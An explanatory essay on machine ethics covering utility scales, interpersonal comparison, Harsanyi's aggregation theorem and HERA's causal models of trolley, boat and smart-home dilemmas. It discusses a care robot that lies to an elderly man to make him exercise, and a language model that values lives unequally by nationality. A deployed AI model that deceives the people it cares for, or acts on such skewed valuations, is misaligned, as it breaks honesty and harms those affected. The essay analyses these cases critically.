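It is hard to say who made the moral decision when the numbers come from a language model. Presumably nobody at OpenAI decided that ten Americans are worth one person in Japan. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that training data explain why different models' utilities resemble each other. If they are right, the responsibility is spread over a vast number of writers who were not answering the moral question. The later tests show that the person who writes the prompt also influences the numbers.

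Mazeika and colleagues propose replacing such accidental values with those of a citizens' assembly, a representative group of people who deliberate on a public question. They retrained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to match the preferences of a simulated assembly, and its agreement with the majority on new questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. For each question, a larger language model played six citizens with profiles based on American census data, so the new values also came from a language model.

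## Whether the numbers can be added

A program such as JEREMY adds its numbers together, but addition makes sense for only some kinds of number. Two sacks of 4 and 5 kilograms weigh 9 kilograms together, while adding two footballers' shirt numbers is meaningless because a shirt number is only a name. Scores for pleasure, health and harm fall somewhere between these cases.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

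In the 1930s, a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science spent seven years debating whether anyone can measure sensation, without agreeing. One member argued that laws about the intensity of sensations are meaningless until someone explains what it means to add one sensation to another. The committee's main example was a loudness scale that the psychologist S. S. Stevens had helped to devise. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) replied that there are several kinds of measurement, each with its own ways of rescaling the numbers without changing the information they carry.

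| Scale | What the numbers record | Permissible rescaling | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Which of two things is greater | Any change that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Also how the differences compare in size | Multiply by a positive constant, then add any constant | Temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | Also how many times greater one thing is than another | Multiply by a positive constant | Length |

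A calculation's result should hold under every permissible rescaling of the measurements. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) explains that inches and centimetres are equally legitimate, so a conclusion about length should not depend on which is used. When a program compares actions, rescaling may change their totals but must not change their ranking. If the ranking changes, the program's verdict came from an arbitrary choice of scale.

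Death counts can be added because they are on a ratio scale. An interval scale, which has an arbitrary zero point, can also be enough. If a person appears under every option, adding 10 to all of that person's scores raises every option's total by 10, so the ranking stays the same.

JEREMY's formula is more demanding because it multiplies each amount by a likelihood. An action that is very likely (0.8) to please someone somewhat (1) scores 0.8, and one that is somewhat likely (0.5) to please them greatly (2) scores 1.0. If a programmer adds 1 to every amount, the scores become 1.6 and 1.5, and the order reverses. This happens because the formula leaves out the remaining chance that the person feels neither pleasure nor displeasure, which is harmless only if "neither" is worth exactly zero. After the shift it is worth 1, and including it gives 1.8 and 2.0, which restores the original order.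 JEREMY therefore needs a true zero. Pleasure plausibly has one, at the point where a feeling is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, but the utilities that Hendrycks and colleagues' language model learned from ranked pairs do not.

### Three verdicts that depend on the coding

Everyone can agree that "very pleasurable" is better than "somewhat pleasurable", but the words don't specify how much better. Suppose one action would greatly please one person, a second action would mildly please two people, and all these effects are very likely. With JEREMY's code of 2 for "very", the two actions tie. Some other codes would favor the first action, and others the second.

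| Code for "very" | One person very pleased | Two people somewhat pleased |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

All three codings keep the labels in order. If the labels show only order, the codings are equally correct, and the program has no basis for choosing between the actions.

Stevens thought that psychologists strictly shouldn't average ordinal ratings, but he tolerated the practice because it often leads to fruitful results and the averages are wrong only to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. This defence is weaker for moral arithmetic. A psychologist can check whether an average rating predicts anything, but no later observation would show that JEREMY's total is a useful approximation.

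The bottom of the scale causes a different problem, because the label "very displeasurable" covers both agony and a thoroughly unpleasant afternoon. One person who is very likely to be in agony scores −2 × 0.8 = −1.6. Three people who are very likely to be mildly displeased score −0.8 each, or −2.4 together, so JEREMY chooses the agony. Changing the label's code to −10 would lower the agony's score to −8, but JEREMY would then mildly displease nine people to spare one person the unpleasant afternoon. The scale needs more levels to score the two experiences differently.

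Scoring the absence of a good can also change the verdict. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) describes a care robot whose goal is to get an elderly man, Mr Smith, to exercise. The robot falsely tells him that it will be sent to the junkyard if it fails. He believes it, exercises and becomes healthy. The paper's model gives his false belief −1, health +5 and ill health −5, so lying scores higher, with 4 against −5 for not lying.

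Suppose that the lie does more serious harm, worth −7. Lying then totals −7 + 5 = −2. Honesty leaves Mr Smith unhealthy and totals −5, so lying still scores higher. But a designer might reasonably score ill health as 0, since it is simply the absence of health. Honesty then scores higher, with 0 against −2, although the harm of the lie and the value of health have not changed.

The verdict depends on the gap between the scores for health and ill health, which is 10 in one version and 5 in the other. Lying scores higher when the gap is larger than 7. Lindner and colleagues give health a positive score and ill health a negative one, but they score a false belief and not its absence, so health in effect counts double. The doubling does no harm in their trolley example, because every death scores −1 and every survival +1. A designer can avoid the problem by choosing one baseline and scoring every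 consequence as a difference from it.

### Comparing one person with another

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to work out the size of the steps between a person's utilities from their choices between gambles. If those choices satisfy certain axioms of consistency, we can assign utilities to the outcomes so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. These utilities form an interval scale.

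For JEREMY, one could ask the friend in hospital to compare a visit that is certain to be somewhat pleasurable with one that could be either very pleasurable or indifferent, and to say what chance of the very pleasurable visit would make the two options equally good. An answer of one in two supports coding "very" as 2, one in three supports 3, and two in three supports 1.5. The choice among the codings above would then depend on the friend's attitude to risk.

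A utility function can describe one person's choices, but individual utility functions alone give no meaning to comparisons between people. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* gives the example of Alice, whose utility goes up by 1 from tea to coffee, and Bob, whose utility goes up by 2 from beer to vodka. It doesn't follow that Bob cares more, because multiplying all of Alice's utilities by 10 would describe her choices just as well.

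Many economists have concluded that comparing utility between people is impossible or at least unscientific. *Welfare Economics*, an essay on a utilitarian website, traces this view to Lionel Robbins, who argued in the 1930s that each mind is inscrutable to others. Kenneth Arrow wrote in 1951 that interpersonal comparison of utilities "has no meaning". *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) contrasts this remark with John Harsanyi's defence of adding utilities. Even Bentham had doubts, writing that "you might as well pretend to add 20 apples to 20 pears" (quoted in Binmore's *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, 2009).

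Yet people compare utilities all the time. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Harsanyi (2008) imagines having a spare ticket to a Mozart concert and wondering which friend would enjoy it most. This question compares differences, meaning how much each friend would gain. Asking which friend is better off compares levels. A utilitarian sum requires only comparisons of differences, so people's scales must share a unit but can have different zeros. A rule that gives priority to the worst-off person requires comparisons of levels.

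Harsanyi's own proposal starts from the idea that tastes have causes. If two people had the same genes, upbringing and experience, they would get the same utility from the same circumstances. So there should be a single function V, the same for everyone, that gives a person's utility from their circumstances A and their psychological characteristics R:

utility of person i = V(Aᵢ, Rᵢ)

Nobody knows V, so people estimate it roughly, and they make more mistakes about people whose backgrounds differ from their own. Harsanyi replied to Robbins that a judgement can be mistaken without being meaningless. He admitted that some cases are hard. Admirers of an obscure kind of abstract art, for example, may enjoy it deeply or may be deceiving themselves.

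This seems right about the concert ticket. But V gives a common unit only if the psychological laws determine how strong a feeling is as well as which things a person prefers. Harsanyi also proposed imagining an equal chance of being each member of society. Gandjour argues that this model and several newer ones don't provide a way to compare the strength of different people's preferences. Someone using Harsanyi's method to choose between a society that is good for Alice and one that is good for Bob must already have a view on how much each outcome matters to each of them.

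Other proposals build the unit from the preferences themselves. The zero–one rule gives everyone's worst option 0 and best option 1. Variance normalisation instead makes the spread of each person's utilities equal, by dividing them by their standard deviation. Suppose Ann and Ben are choosing a restaurant, and the zero–one rule gives these scores:

| | Thai | Pizza | Curry | Sushi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
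| Ann | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total, zero–one | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total, equal variance | 2.38 | 2.24 | 2 | 0 |

The zero–one rule picks pizza, but equalising the variance picks the Thai restaurant. Ann has one clear favourite, the Thai restaurant, and dividing her utilities by their smaller standard deviation enlarges her preference for it. Amartya Sen objected that the zero–one rule looks no fairer than other rules, such as setting each person's worst option to 0 and making their utilities add up to 1. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* tentatively favours equal variance, arguing that it best gives each party an equal say. The argument is mainly about comparing moral theories, but its authors expect it to apply to people too.

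If a program normalises utilities separately for each decision, its recommendations can form a cycle. With only two options, the zero–one rule gives each person's favourite 1 and the other option 0, so it becomes a majority vote. Suppose three people rank three options as ABC, BCA and CAB. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. To avoid this, a program must normalise over all the choices a person might face, but JEREMY stores only the options that its user has entered.

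Giving everyone the same scale can also be unfair, because a patient choosing between agony and relief gets the same range as someone choosing between two brands of tea. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued that the zero–one rule is unfair but is the only way to compare preferences, and he took this as a reason not to identify well-being with satisfied preferences. In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Weintraub rejects the claim that it is the only way.

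One alternative is to use the smallest difference a person can notice as the unit of utility. *Weighted Utilitarianism* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2018) starts from the psychological finding that people cannot perceive very small differences. The number of just-noticeable steps between two options then measures how much someone gains. This unit doesn't depend on arbitrary numerals, but it favours people with finer perception. A wine taster who can distinguish twenty grades between the cheapest bottle and the best would count for more than a guest who can distinguish three, even if the guest enjoys the good wine just as much.

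### The utility monster

Even with a perfect common unit, maximizing the sum might not be acceptable. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a being that gets far more utility from resources than anyone else does. If an apple is worth 1 unit of utility to an ordinary person and 100 to the monster, sharing 50 apples among 50 people produces 50 units, while giving them all to the monster produces 5,000. A utilitarian program would feed the monster, even while everyone else starved, if its gains were large enough.

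The philosopher Derek Parfit replied that we cannot really imagine a being with millions of times the well-being of a very fortunate person, so our intuitions about it are poor evidence. In ordinary cases, the fiftieth apple is also worth much less than the first. But the example works for any being whose gains stay larger than other people's losses, and a large enough difference in sensitivity would ensure that. A rule that always helps the worst-off person avoids Nozick's monster, but it would keep giving resources to a miserable being even if each apple helped only slightly.

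A person's preferences can make them a utility monster even if they have no unusual capacity for pleasure. Tomasik (2013), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, considers someone who would refuse one second of torture even in return for eternal bliss. Taken literally, this preference makes the torture infinitely bad compared with the bliss, and one infinite term would outweigh everyone else's utilities. Tomasik would treat the preference as extremely strong but finite. The utilities can then still be added, but somebody has to choose the finite number, because the person's own choices don't determine it.

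### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Bentham told his readers to sum the good and bad tendencies of an act, but gave no argument for summing. Harsanyi supplied one in 1955. His theorem concerns a fixed group of people and a set of lotteries, each of which assigns probabilities to outcomes. It has three premises:

1. Each person's ranking of the lotteries satisfies the axioms of expected utility.
2. The overall ranking, which says which lotteries are better for the group, satisfies them too.
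3. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, they are equally good overall. If one lottery is at least as good for everyone and better for someone, it is better overall.

It follows that the overall ranking has a utility function of the form

overall utility = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b

Here each u is one person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, each a can be a positive weight, and b is a constant.

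A small example shows where the addition comes from. Option X gives Ann a utility of 1 and Ben 0, option Y gives Ann 0 and Ben 1, and option Z gives each of them 0.5. A fair coin toss between X and Y gives each of them an expected utility of 0.5, so both are indifferent between the toss and Z. The third premise then implies that the toss and Z are equally good overall, and the second implies that the overall value of the toss is the average of the values of X and Y. Z must therefore have that same average value, with nothing added for being more equal. Applying the same reasoning to other mixtures produces the weighted sum.

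Harsanyi's theorem does not determine how much weight each person's utility gets. Rescaling each person's utility can make all the weights equal to 1, but the choice of scale is arbitrary. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, accepts that Harsanyi established at most weighted utilitarianism. A designer who relies on the theorem still needs some other way to compare utility between people.

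The premises are also open to doubt. If the weights are equal, X and Y are equally good overall, so by the second premise tossing a coin between them is no better than choosing X. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the toss is better because it gives Ben a fair chance. Someone who agrees with Diamond has to give up the second premise for the overall ranking. However, *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that if the third premise is violated only slightly, the overall utility is still close to a weighted sum.

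### The objection of Sen and Weymark

Sen and the economist John Weymark accepted the mathematics of Harsanyi's theorem but denied that it supports utilitarianism. Sen wrote that the theorem "does not yield utilitarianism as such". Utilitarians want to add up welfare, but the theorem adds up utilities inferred from preferences between gambles, and these may not measure welfare.

Suppose that people are cautious, and that each person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is the square root of their welfare. One policy gives Ann a welfare of 100 and Ben 0, and another gives each of them 36. Total welfare is 100 under the unequal policy and 72 under the equal one, so a classical utilitarian prefers the unequal policy. Harsanyi's sum, with equal weights, is 10 under the unequal policy and 12 under the equal one, so it ranks the equal policy higher. His sum therefore gives priority to the welfare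 of people who are badly off, as a rival theory to utilitarianism does.

Weymark added that whether utilities are summed depends on how preferences are represented as numbers. If every utility u is replaced by eᵘ, the new numbers represent the same preferences, because they rank each person's lotteries in the same order. But the option with the highest sum of the old utilities has the highest product of the new ones.

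Harsanyi called it a "cumbersome camouflage operation" to use these utilities to choose policies while refusing to call them welfare. Greaves, who considers the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup", concedes that Harsanyi missed Sen's point but offers a better defence. Before decision theory, words such as "well-being" and "happiness" were too imprecise to settle how large one gain is compared with another. Without a convention for measuring such changes, there may be no fact about whether Ann's rise from 36 to 100 is larger or smaller than Ben's fall from 36 to 0. On this view, the square roots in the example compare one precise measure with another and do not expose a mistake.

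Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, give a reply that does not rely on the meaning of words. They start with a classical utilitarian who already has measures of welfare and adds them to rank outcomes that are certain. They then assume that this utilitarian can extend the ranking to lotteries while satisfying Harsanyi's premises. The extended ranking must follow a weighted sum of people's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, but it must also match the ranking by total welfare when outcomes are certain. Given enough variety in people's situations, the two sums can always give the same ranking only if each person's utility is a straight-line function of their welfare, which rules out the square roots.

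So a utilitarian who accepts Harsanyi's premises has to accept his utilities as well. Sen can still reject the premises, and in the square-root example he would have good reason to. A classical utilitarian compares average welfare, and so prefers an even chance of 0 or 100 units for everyone, which averages 50, to a certain 49. Every cautious person would prefer the 49, and the utilitarian violates the third premise by overruling them. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether welfare or people's preferences should decide. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) granted that the philosophers John Broome and Mathias Risse had identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had overlooked, but he was not persuaded that their proposal met the objection.

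Programs such as JEREMY face this problem even before they add across people. They multiply pleasure ratings by likelihoods, which treats half the chance of twice the pleasure as equally good. The ratings therefore have to work as von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which represent a person's preferences among gambles. But the user enters how pleasurable an outcome would be, not which gambles the affected person would accept. If people are risk-averse about pleasure, JEREMY will recommend risks for them that they would turn down.

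### Repairing the scale

A designer can stop any single person from dominating the total by limiting the scale. JEREMY's limits of −2 and 2 exclude the utility monster, but they also make agony count for less than three mild annoyances. Wider limits give agony more weight but also allow a less extreme utility monster. Normalising each person's range also excludes utility monsters, but it gives a patient's agony the same weight as someone else's choice of tea. MoralDM, a program that models human moral decisions, avoids some of the false precision of these scales by comparing orders of magnitude.

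Sensitivity analysis checks how much the verdict depends on the scale by repeating the calculation with different codes. JEREMY's verdict in the hospital example is surprisingly robust. If "very pleasurable" scores v and "somewhat displeasurable" scores −d, the visit totals 0.8v − 0.5d and the concert 0.5v − 0.8d. The visit therefore leads by 0.3(v + d), which is positive as long as pleasure scores above zero and displeasure below it. In the lying example, however, the verdict changes when the score for ill health passes −2, so a designer would know to consider that score more carefully.

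The hospital verdict is much less secure if the two people's units can differ. The concert wins whatever the codes if the visitor's feelings are given a weight of more than 1.6, and varying only the codes would miss this.

Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, models comparisons in which only some pairs of situations have a definite order. A program could do something similar by reporting a verdict only when it holds under every reasonable coding and ratio of units. It could recommend the visit if it assumed that neither person's feelings were more than one and a half times as strong as the other's, but it would have to withhold a verdict if it allowed a factor of two. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) is part of related work on combining the preferences of people who each have several utility functions and cannot rank every pair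 of options.

When two options involve the same people, the people's units are equal and all the effects are equally likely, a simple test shows whether one option ranks higher under every numerical coding of the labels. For every level of the scale, that option must have at least as many people at that level or higher as the other does, and for at least one level it must have more. Neither greatly pleasing one person nor mildly pleasing two passes this test against the other, because the first option has more people who are greatly pleased and the second has more who are at least mildly pleased.

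Lindner and colleagues take a less strict approach, in which a robot assigns probabilities to several sets of utilities. In their example, the robot doesn't know whether baking a cake is good or whether killing three people is good, so it starts with four equally likely models that cover every combination. Each action is permissible under the utilitarian principle in two of the four, so the robot's belief that killing is permissible is 0.5. After it has seen someone praise a cake and someone condemn a death, that belief falls to 0.2, and its belief that baking is permissible rises to 0.8. These figures measure how likely an action is to be permissible but not how bad a mistake would be, and a mistake about killing is far worse than one about cake.

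Withholding a verdict gives up completeness, one of the four criteria JEREMY's designers used to judge ethical theories. This can be acceptable in an advisory program, which Anderson and colleagues suggest could leave a difficult decision to its user where ethical experts disagree. But when a vehicle is about to crash, staying on course is also a choice, so its designer has to specify what it will do if it reaches no verdict.

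Somebody also has to decide which codings are reasonable. If the range includes every coding that keeps the order, the program will give no answer in most hard cases. If a designer considers only codes for "very" between 2.5 and 4, greatly pleasing one person will always outweigh mildly pleasing two, and the program will report this as a robust result.

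## Rules that turn values into a verdict

The hospital visit scores higher than the concert under any sensible coding of JEREMY's labels, but a program that uses a different rule can still choose another option. Suppose the user has two more options. A telephone call is somewhat likely to please the friend a little, without making the user any less happy. Staying at home without calling would very likely make the friend a little unhappy, just as going to the concert would.

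| Option | Friend | User | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit | 1.6 | −0.5 | 1.1 |
| Telephone | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Concert | −0.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Stay at home | −0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |

Designers of machine ethics systems have proposed several rules for reading such a table:

- Maximising the sum, as JEREMY does, selects the visit.
- Choosing the least bad outcome means comparing the worst consequence of each option. Nobody is worse off than 0 after the telephone call, so this rule selects the call.
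- Satisficing means accepting any option that is good enough. If "good enough" means a total above zero, everything except staying at home qualifies.
- The Pareto principle rejects an option only if another is better in some respect and worse in none. It rejects staying at home, because calling is better for the friend and no worse for the user, and it permits the other three.
- The principle of double effect permits a bad effect as an unintended and proportionate side effect, but not as a means. The visit passes, since the user's discomfort does nothing to cheer the friend up. The concert passes if the user goes for the music and fails if the user goes in order to upset the friend, although the numbers are the same.

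*Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* recommends satisficing, with a stricter standard. A decision is adequate if it makes some people happier without causing anyone unhappiness. The paper's imagined medical agent, HedonMed, finds all the actions that meet this standard and carries out any one of them. In the table, only the telephone call qualifies. The standard is strangely demanding for a rule meant to accept less than the best. In a dilemma where every option hurts somebody, no option may meet it. The paper also describes a doctor who leaves Paul in mild pain because Peter will die without the same medicine. This meets the standard only if leaving Paul with a pain he already has doesn't count as causing him unhappiness, so the verdict depends on a baseline, as it did for harm.

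*Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues, 2022) lists further rules that researchers have programmed. One forbids actions with only bad consequences, and another forbids actions whose bad consequences outweigh the good. Neither compares an action with its alternatives, so both would permit the concert even though the visit has a much higher total.

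### HERA's causal agency models

To apply double effect, a program needs to know what the agent intends and which events cause which others. A table of scores contains neither. HERA, short for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents", is a software library that adds this information. Lindner and colleagues designed it to check the same action against several rules. They argue that an action that passes all of them is likely to be acceptable to more people, and that when the rules disagree a robot can hesitate and ask a human being. HERA describes a dilemma with a causal agency model, which has six parts:

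- A is the set of possible actions.
- C is the set of consequences, each of which either happens or does not.
- F is a set of structural equations, one for each consequence, giving the conditions under which it happens.
- I lists what the agent intends by each action.
- u gives a whole-number utility to each action and consequence.
- W is the set of options, each of which contains exactly one action.

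The equations may not run in a circle, so the program can start from the action and work out every consequence in turn.

In the trolley dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander throws a switch, which sends it on to a side track where it will kill one. The model has two equations:

one dies := switch

five die := not switch

The death of the one person scores −1 and the deaths of the five score −5, while their survival scores +1 and +5. Throwing the switch therefore totals −1 + 5 = 4, and refraining totals 1 − 5 = −4. The bystander who throws the switch intends that the five do not die.

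HERA identifies causes with the but-for test, which is also common in law. An event y is a but-for cause of z if both happen under the chosen option, and z would not happen if the program set y to false and recalculated everything that depends on it. Throwing the switch is a but-for cause of the one person's death and of the five people's survival. The one person's death is not a cause of the five people's survival. If the program sets that death to false, the five still survive, because the trolley has already left their track.

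Each moral rule is a formula that a model either satisfies or does not:

- Under the utilitarian principle, an option is permissible if the utilities of everything that holds under it add up to at least as much as they do under every other option.
- Under the Pareto principle, an option is permissible if no other option dominates it. Option q dominates option p if q keeps all of p's good consequences and adds no bad ones, and also either gains a good consequence or avoids a bad one.
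- Under the principle of double effect, the action itself must have a utility of at least 0. The agent must intend some consequence with positive utility and none with negative utility. No consequence with negative utility may be a but-for cause of one with positive utility. The consequences that the action causes must have a total utility above 0.

The Pareto formula uses only the signs of the utilities, so it avoids the problems of scale that arise when utilities are added. But for the same reason, it would allow the bystander to do nothing even if the trolley were about to kill five million people, since saving them would still kill one.

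Designers can add other rules to the same framework. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018) adds Immanuel Kant's demand that we never treat people merely as means.

### The trolley, the boat and the lie

In the boat dilemma, an overloaded boat is about to sink with four people on board. If the crew throws the biggest person into the sea, he will die but the other three will live. The equations are:

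ship sinks := not throw

big man dies := throw or ship sinks

other three die := ship sinks

Throwing one man overboard saves the other three, and without the throw all four drown. The man's death scores −1 and the other three deaths score −3, while survival scores +1 and +3. Throwing him overboard therefore totals −1 + 3 = 2, and refraining totals −1 − 3 = −4.

The lying dilemma is the case of Mr Smith and his care robot, in which lying totals 4 and honesty −5 with ill health scored below zero. The equations form a chain from the lie to his false belief, and then to his motivation, exercise and health. Lindner and colleagues report these verdicts:

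| Rule | Throw switch | Refrain | Throw man | Refrain | Lie | Refrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Double effect | Permitted | Not applicable | Permitted | Not applicable | Forbidden | Not applicable |
| Pareto | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted |

Of the three dilemmas, the Pareto principle forbids inaction only in the boat case. The big man dies whatever the crew does, so throwing him overboard saves three people and adds no death. In the other two dilemmas, each option avoids something bad that the other leads to, so neither dominates.

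Double effect is "not applicable" to refraining because these models treat refraining as causing nothing. In their discussion, Lindner and colleagues nevertheless call it permissible not to throw the switch and not to lie. Under a literal reading of the formula, both are impermissible, because the formula requires an intended good consequence and an agent who refrains intends none. A care robot that followed this reading would have no permissible option, so someone must decide separately how the rule treats inaction.

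### Why double effect forbids the lie and allows the throw

Mr Smith's false belief is a but-for cause of his health, because if the program removes the belief, he stays on the sofa. The robot would therefore be using something bad as a means to something good, and no total utility, however high, can make up for that.

The formula permits throwing the man off the boat, although this looks like the same kind of case. Lindner and colleagues explain that the throw is not a but-for cause of his death, because he would otherwise have gone down with the ship. This explanation is strange, since the crew did throw him into the sea.

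The but-for test has a known weakness in such cases. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives the example of Suzy, whose rock breaks a bottle a moment before Billy's would have. By the but-for test, her throw was not a cause, because the bottle would have broken without it. Under Halpern's definition, other facts can be held at their actual values during the test, much as Richens and colleagues held Eve's behaviour fixed when Alice stole Bob's golf clubs. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If that stays fixed and Suzy does not throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause.

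The same repair works for the boat case. The ship did not in fact sink. If that stays fixed and the crew does not throw the man, he lives, so the throw caused his death. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (2026) offers another repair, which removes the preempted causes before applying the but-for test and would presumably give the same answer.

The causal test is flawed, but correcting it doesn't change the verdict. The formula bans using harm as a means, but the man's death doesn't cause the rescue. If the program sets his death to false and leaves the throw in place, the ship still floats and the three still live, because they only needed him off the boat. The final condition also holds, because the consequences of the throw now total 3 − 1 = 2. The formula would permit the throw even if the man had a lifebelt and would have survived the sinking.

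The verdict depends on how the modeller describes the harm. Suppose the modeller adds the consequence "the man is in the sea", gives it a utility of −1, and makes the ship's staying afloat depend on it. A bad consequence is now a but-for cause of the rescue, so double effect forbids throwing him overboard. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. Someone can nearly always describe a harm narrowly enough to claim that the means was something closely connected to it, not the harm itself. The modeller has to pick a description, but the formula doesn't show which one is right.

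A good causal test matters more for rules that forbid causing harm. In an example from Sarmiento and colleagues, two factories lie upstream of a village, one making loudspeakers and the other life-saving medicines. The medicine factory's treatment plant has broken down, so either factory's waste is enough to make the water undrinkable. If both start production at once, neither caused the harm under the but-for test, because the other would have made the water undrinkable anyway. A program that forbade only but-for harm would let both factories start production.

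Sarmiento and colleagues instead use the NESS test, which counts an event as a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the result. Both factories are causes if they start together, but only the loudspeaker factory is a cause if it starts a few hours earlier. They complain that most programs in the field avoid such cases by writing the deaths directly into the actions, or by comparing the world before and after and attributing every change to the agent. A program that used the second shortcut would attribute a death on the track to the bystander even if a hitman had shot the person before the trolley arrived.

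### Cake or death

*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) praises HERA's flexibility but objects that a human being has to build the causal models in advance, and that the robot can't revise them when circumstances change. Lindner and colleagues partly address this by letting the robot learn which consequences are good. In their example of the cake and the killings, known as "cake or death", the robot's four models score three deaths at −3 or +3 and a cake at −1 or +1. It updates them by Bayes' theorem:

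new probability of a model = η × L × old probability

L is the likelihood of what the robot has just observed. It is 0.8 if the observation fits the model, for example if somebody praises a cake and cakes are good in the model, and 0.2 otherwise. The factor η makes the four probabilities add up to 1. After praise for a cake, the products are 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for each model in which cakes are good and 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 for each of the others. The four products add up to 0.5, so η is 2.

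| Model | At the start | After praise for a cake | After condemnation of a death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both bad | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Only cakes good | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Only deaths good | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Both good | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

The robot's belief that an action is permissible is the total probability of the models in which a given rule permits it. The same two observations affect this belief differently under each rule.

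| Rule | Action | At the start | After praise | After condemnation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Bake | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Utilitarian | Kill | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Double effect | Bake | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Double effect | Kill | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Pareto | Bake | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Pareto | Kill | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

A utilitarian robot choosing between killing and baking a cake learns nothing useful from praise for the cake, because its choice depends only on whether deaths are good or bad. If deaths are good, killing is worth 3 and beats baking, and if deaths are bad, baking wins even when cakes are bad too. Double effect doesn't compare the two actions, so the praise immediately makes baking more acceptable. The Pareto principle is the most lenient. It permits both actions when both are bad, because each avoids the harm that the other does.

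The learning is also slow for something so serious. Each condemnation of a death divides the odds that deaths are good by four, so a utilitarian robot needs four condemnations before its belief that it may kill drops below 1 per cent. The robot learns only whether each outcome is good or bad, and the modeller fixes the sizes at 3 and 1.

### The smart home that would not evacuate

A program can apply a rule exactly as written and still reach an absurd verdict. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a case from Juno, a system that reimplements HERA. A smart home can turn on the lights, attempt an evacuation, do both or do neither. There is a fire, and it is dark outside. A simplified version of the model has these equations:

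lights on := turn lights on

people can see := lights on or daylight

people leave house := evacuation attempt and people can see

people are safe := people leave house or no danger in house

People's safety scores 10, and having the lights on scores −1 because they use electricity. Turning on the lights and evacuating therefore totals 9, so a utilitarian program would do it. Juno was using the doctrine of double effect instead, and the home did not evacuate.

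People need the lights to see their way out to safety. The lights have negative utility and are a but-for cause of a good consequence, so the rule forbids the evacuation. It would do so even if their utility were only −0.001. In daylight, nobody needs the lights and this obstacle disappears. The Pareto principle permits the home to evacuate everyone, but also to leave them in the fire, since that saves electricity.

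Dennis and Fisher admit that they did not fully understand the rule's conditions when they wrote the model. Juno's developers could not agree on a fix, but Dennis and Fisher now lean towards scoring the use of electricity as a separate consequence of the lights being on. The cost then becomes a side effect, and the evacuation can go ahead.

But the same edit would excuse the care robot's lie. If the modeller moves the −1 from Mr Smith's false belief to a betrayal of trust that results from it, nothing bad is a means to his health any more, and double effect permits the lie. The edit seems right for the lights, because a lamp that used no electricity would bother nobody. Whether a false belief is bad in itself or only because of its consequences is a philosophical question. A modeller who answers it by checking which version gives the desired verdict is not using the rule to reach that verdict.

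Dennis and Fisher use the case to argue against relying on stakeholders, such as the home's residents, to approve a system's values. Each line of the model looks reasonable, and people without training in logic would probably not notice that the lines together block the evacuation. Dennis and Fisher suggest also specifying scenarios with a known right answer, such as a fire, when the home must always be evacuated, by day or night. Software would then check each scenario under every combination of background conditions. This would have caught the fault, but it only works for scenarios that somebody has thought of.

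### Judging whole plans

So far each option has been a single action, or a pair treated as one. A robot that carries out a series of actions can go wrong by judging them separately. If it has to wake a patient (utility −1) to give a medicine (utility 5), a utilitarian test of the first step alone would forbid waking the patient. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) therefore applies the rules to a whole plan and its final state. It compares the trolley dilemma with its footbridge version, in which the only way to save the five is to push a big man off a bridge into the trolley's path.

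| Rule | What it forbids in a plan | Throw switch | Push man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | Any action that is bad in itself | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Utilitarianism | A final state worse than another reachable one | Permitted | Permitted |
| Do no harm | A final harm that would be absent if the agent skipped some of the plan's actions | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Asimovian | A final harm that any other plan would avoid | Forbidden | Forbidden |
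| No instrumental harm | A final harm that is a means to the goal | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Double effect | Bad actions, bad goals, harmful means or a final total of 0 or less | Permitted | Forbidden |

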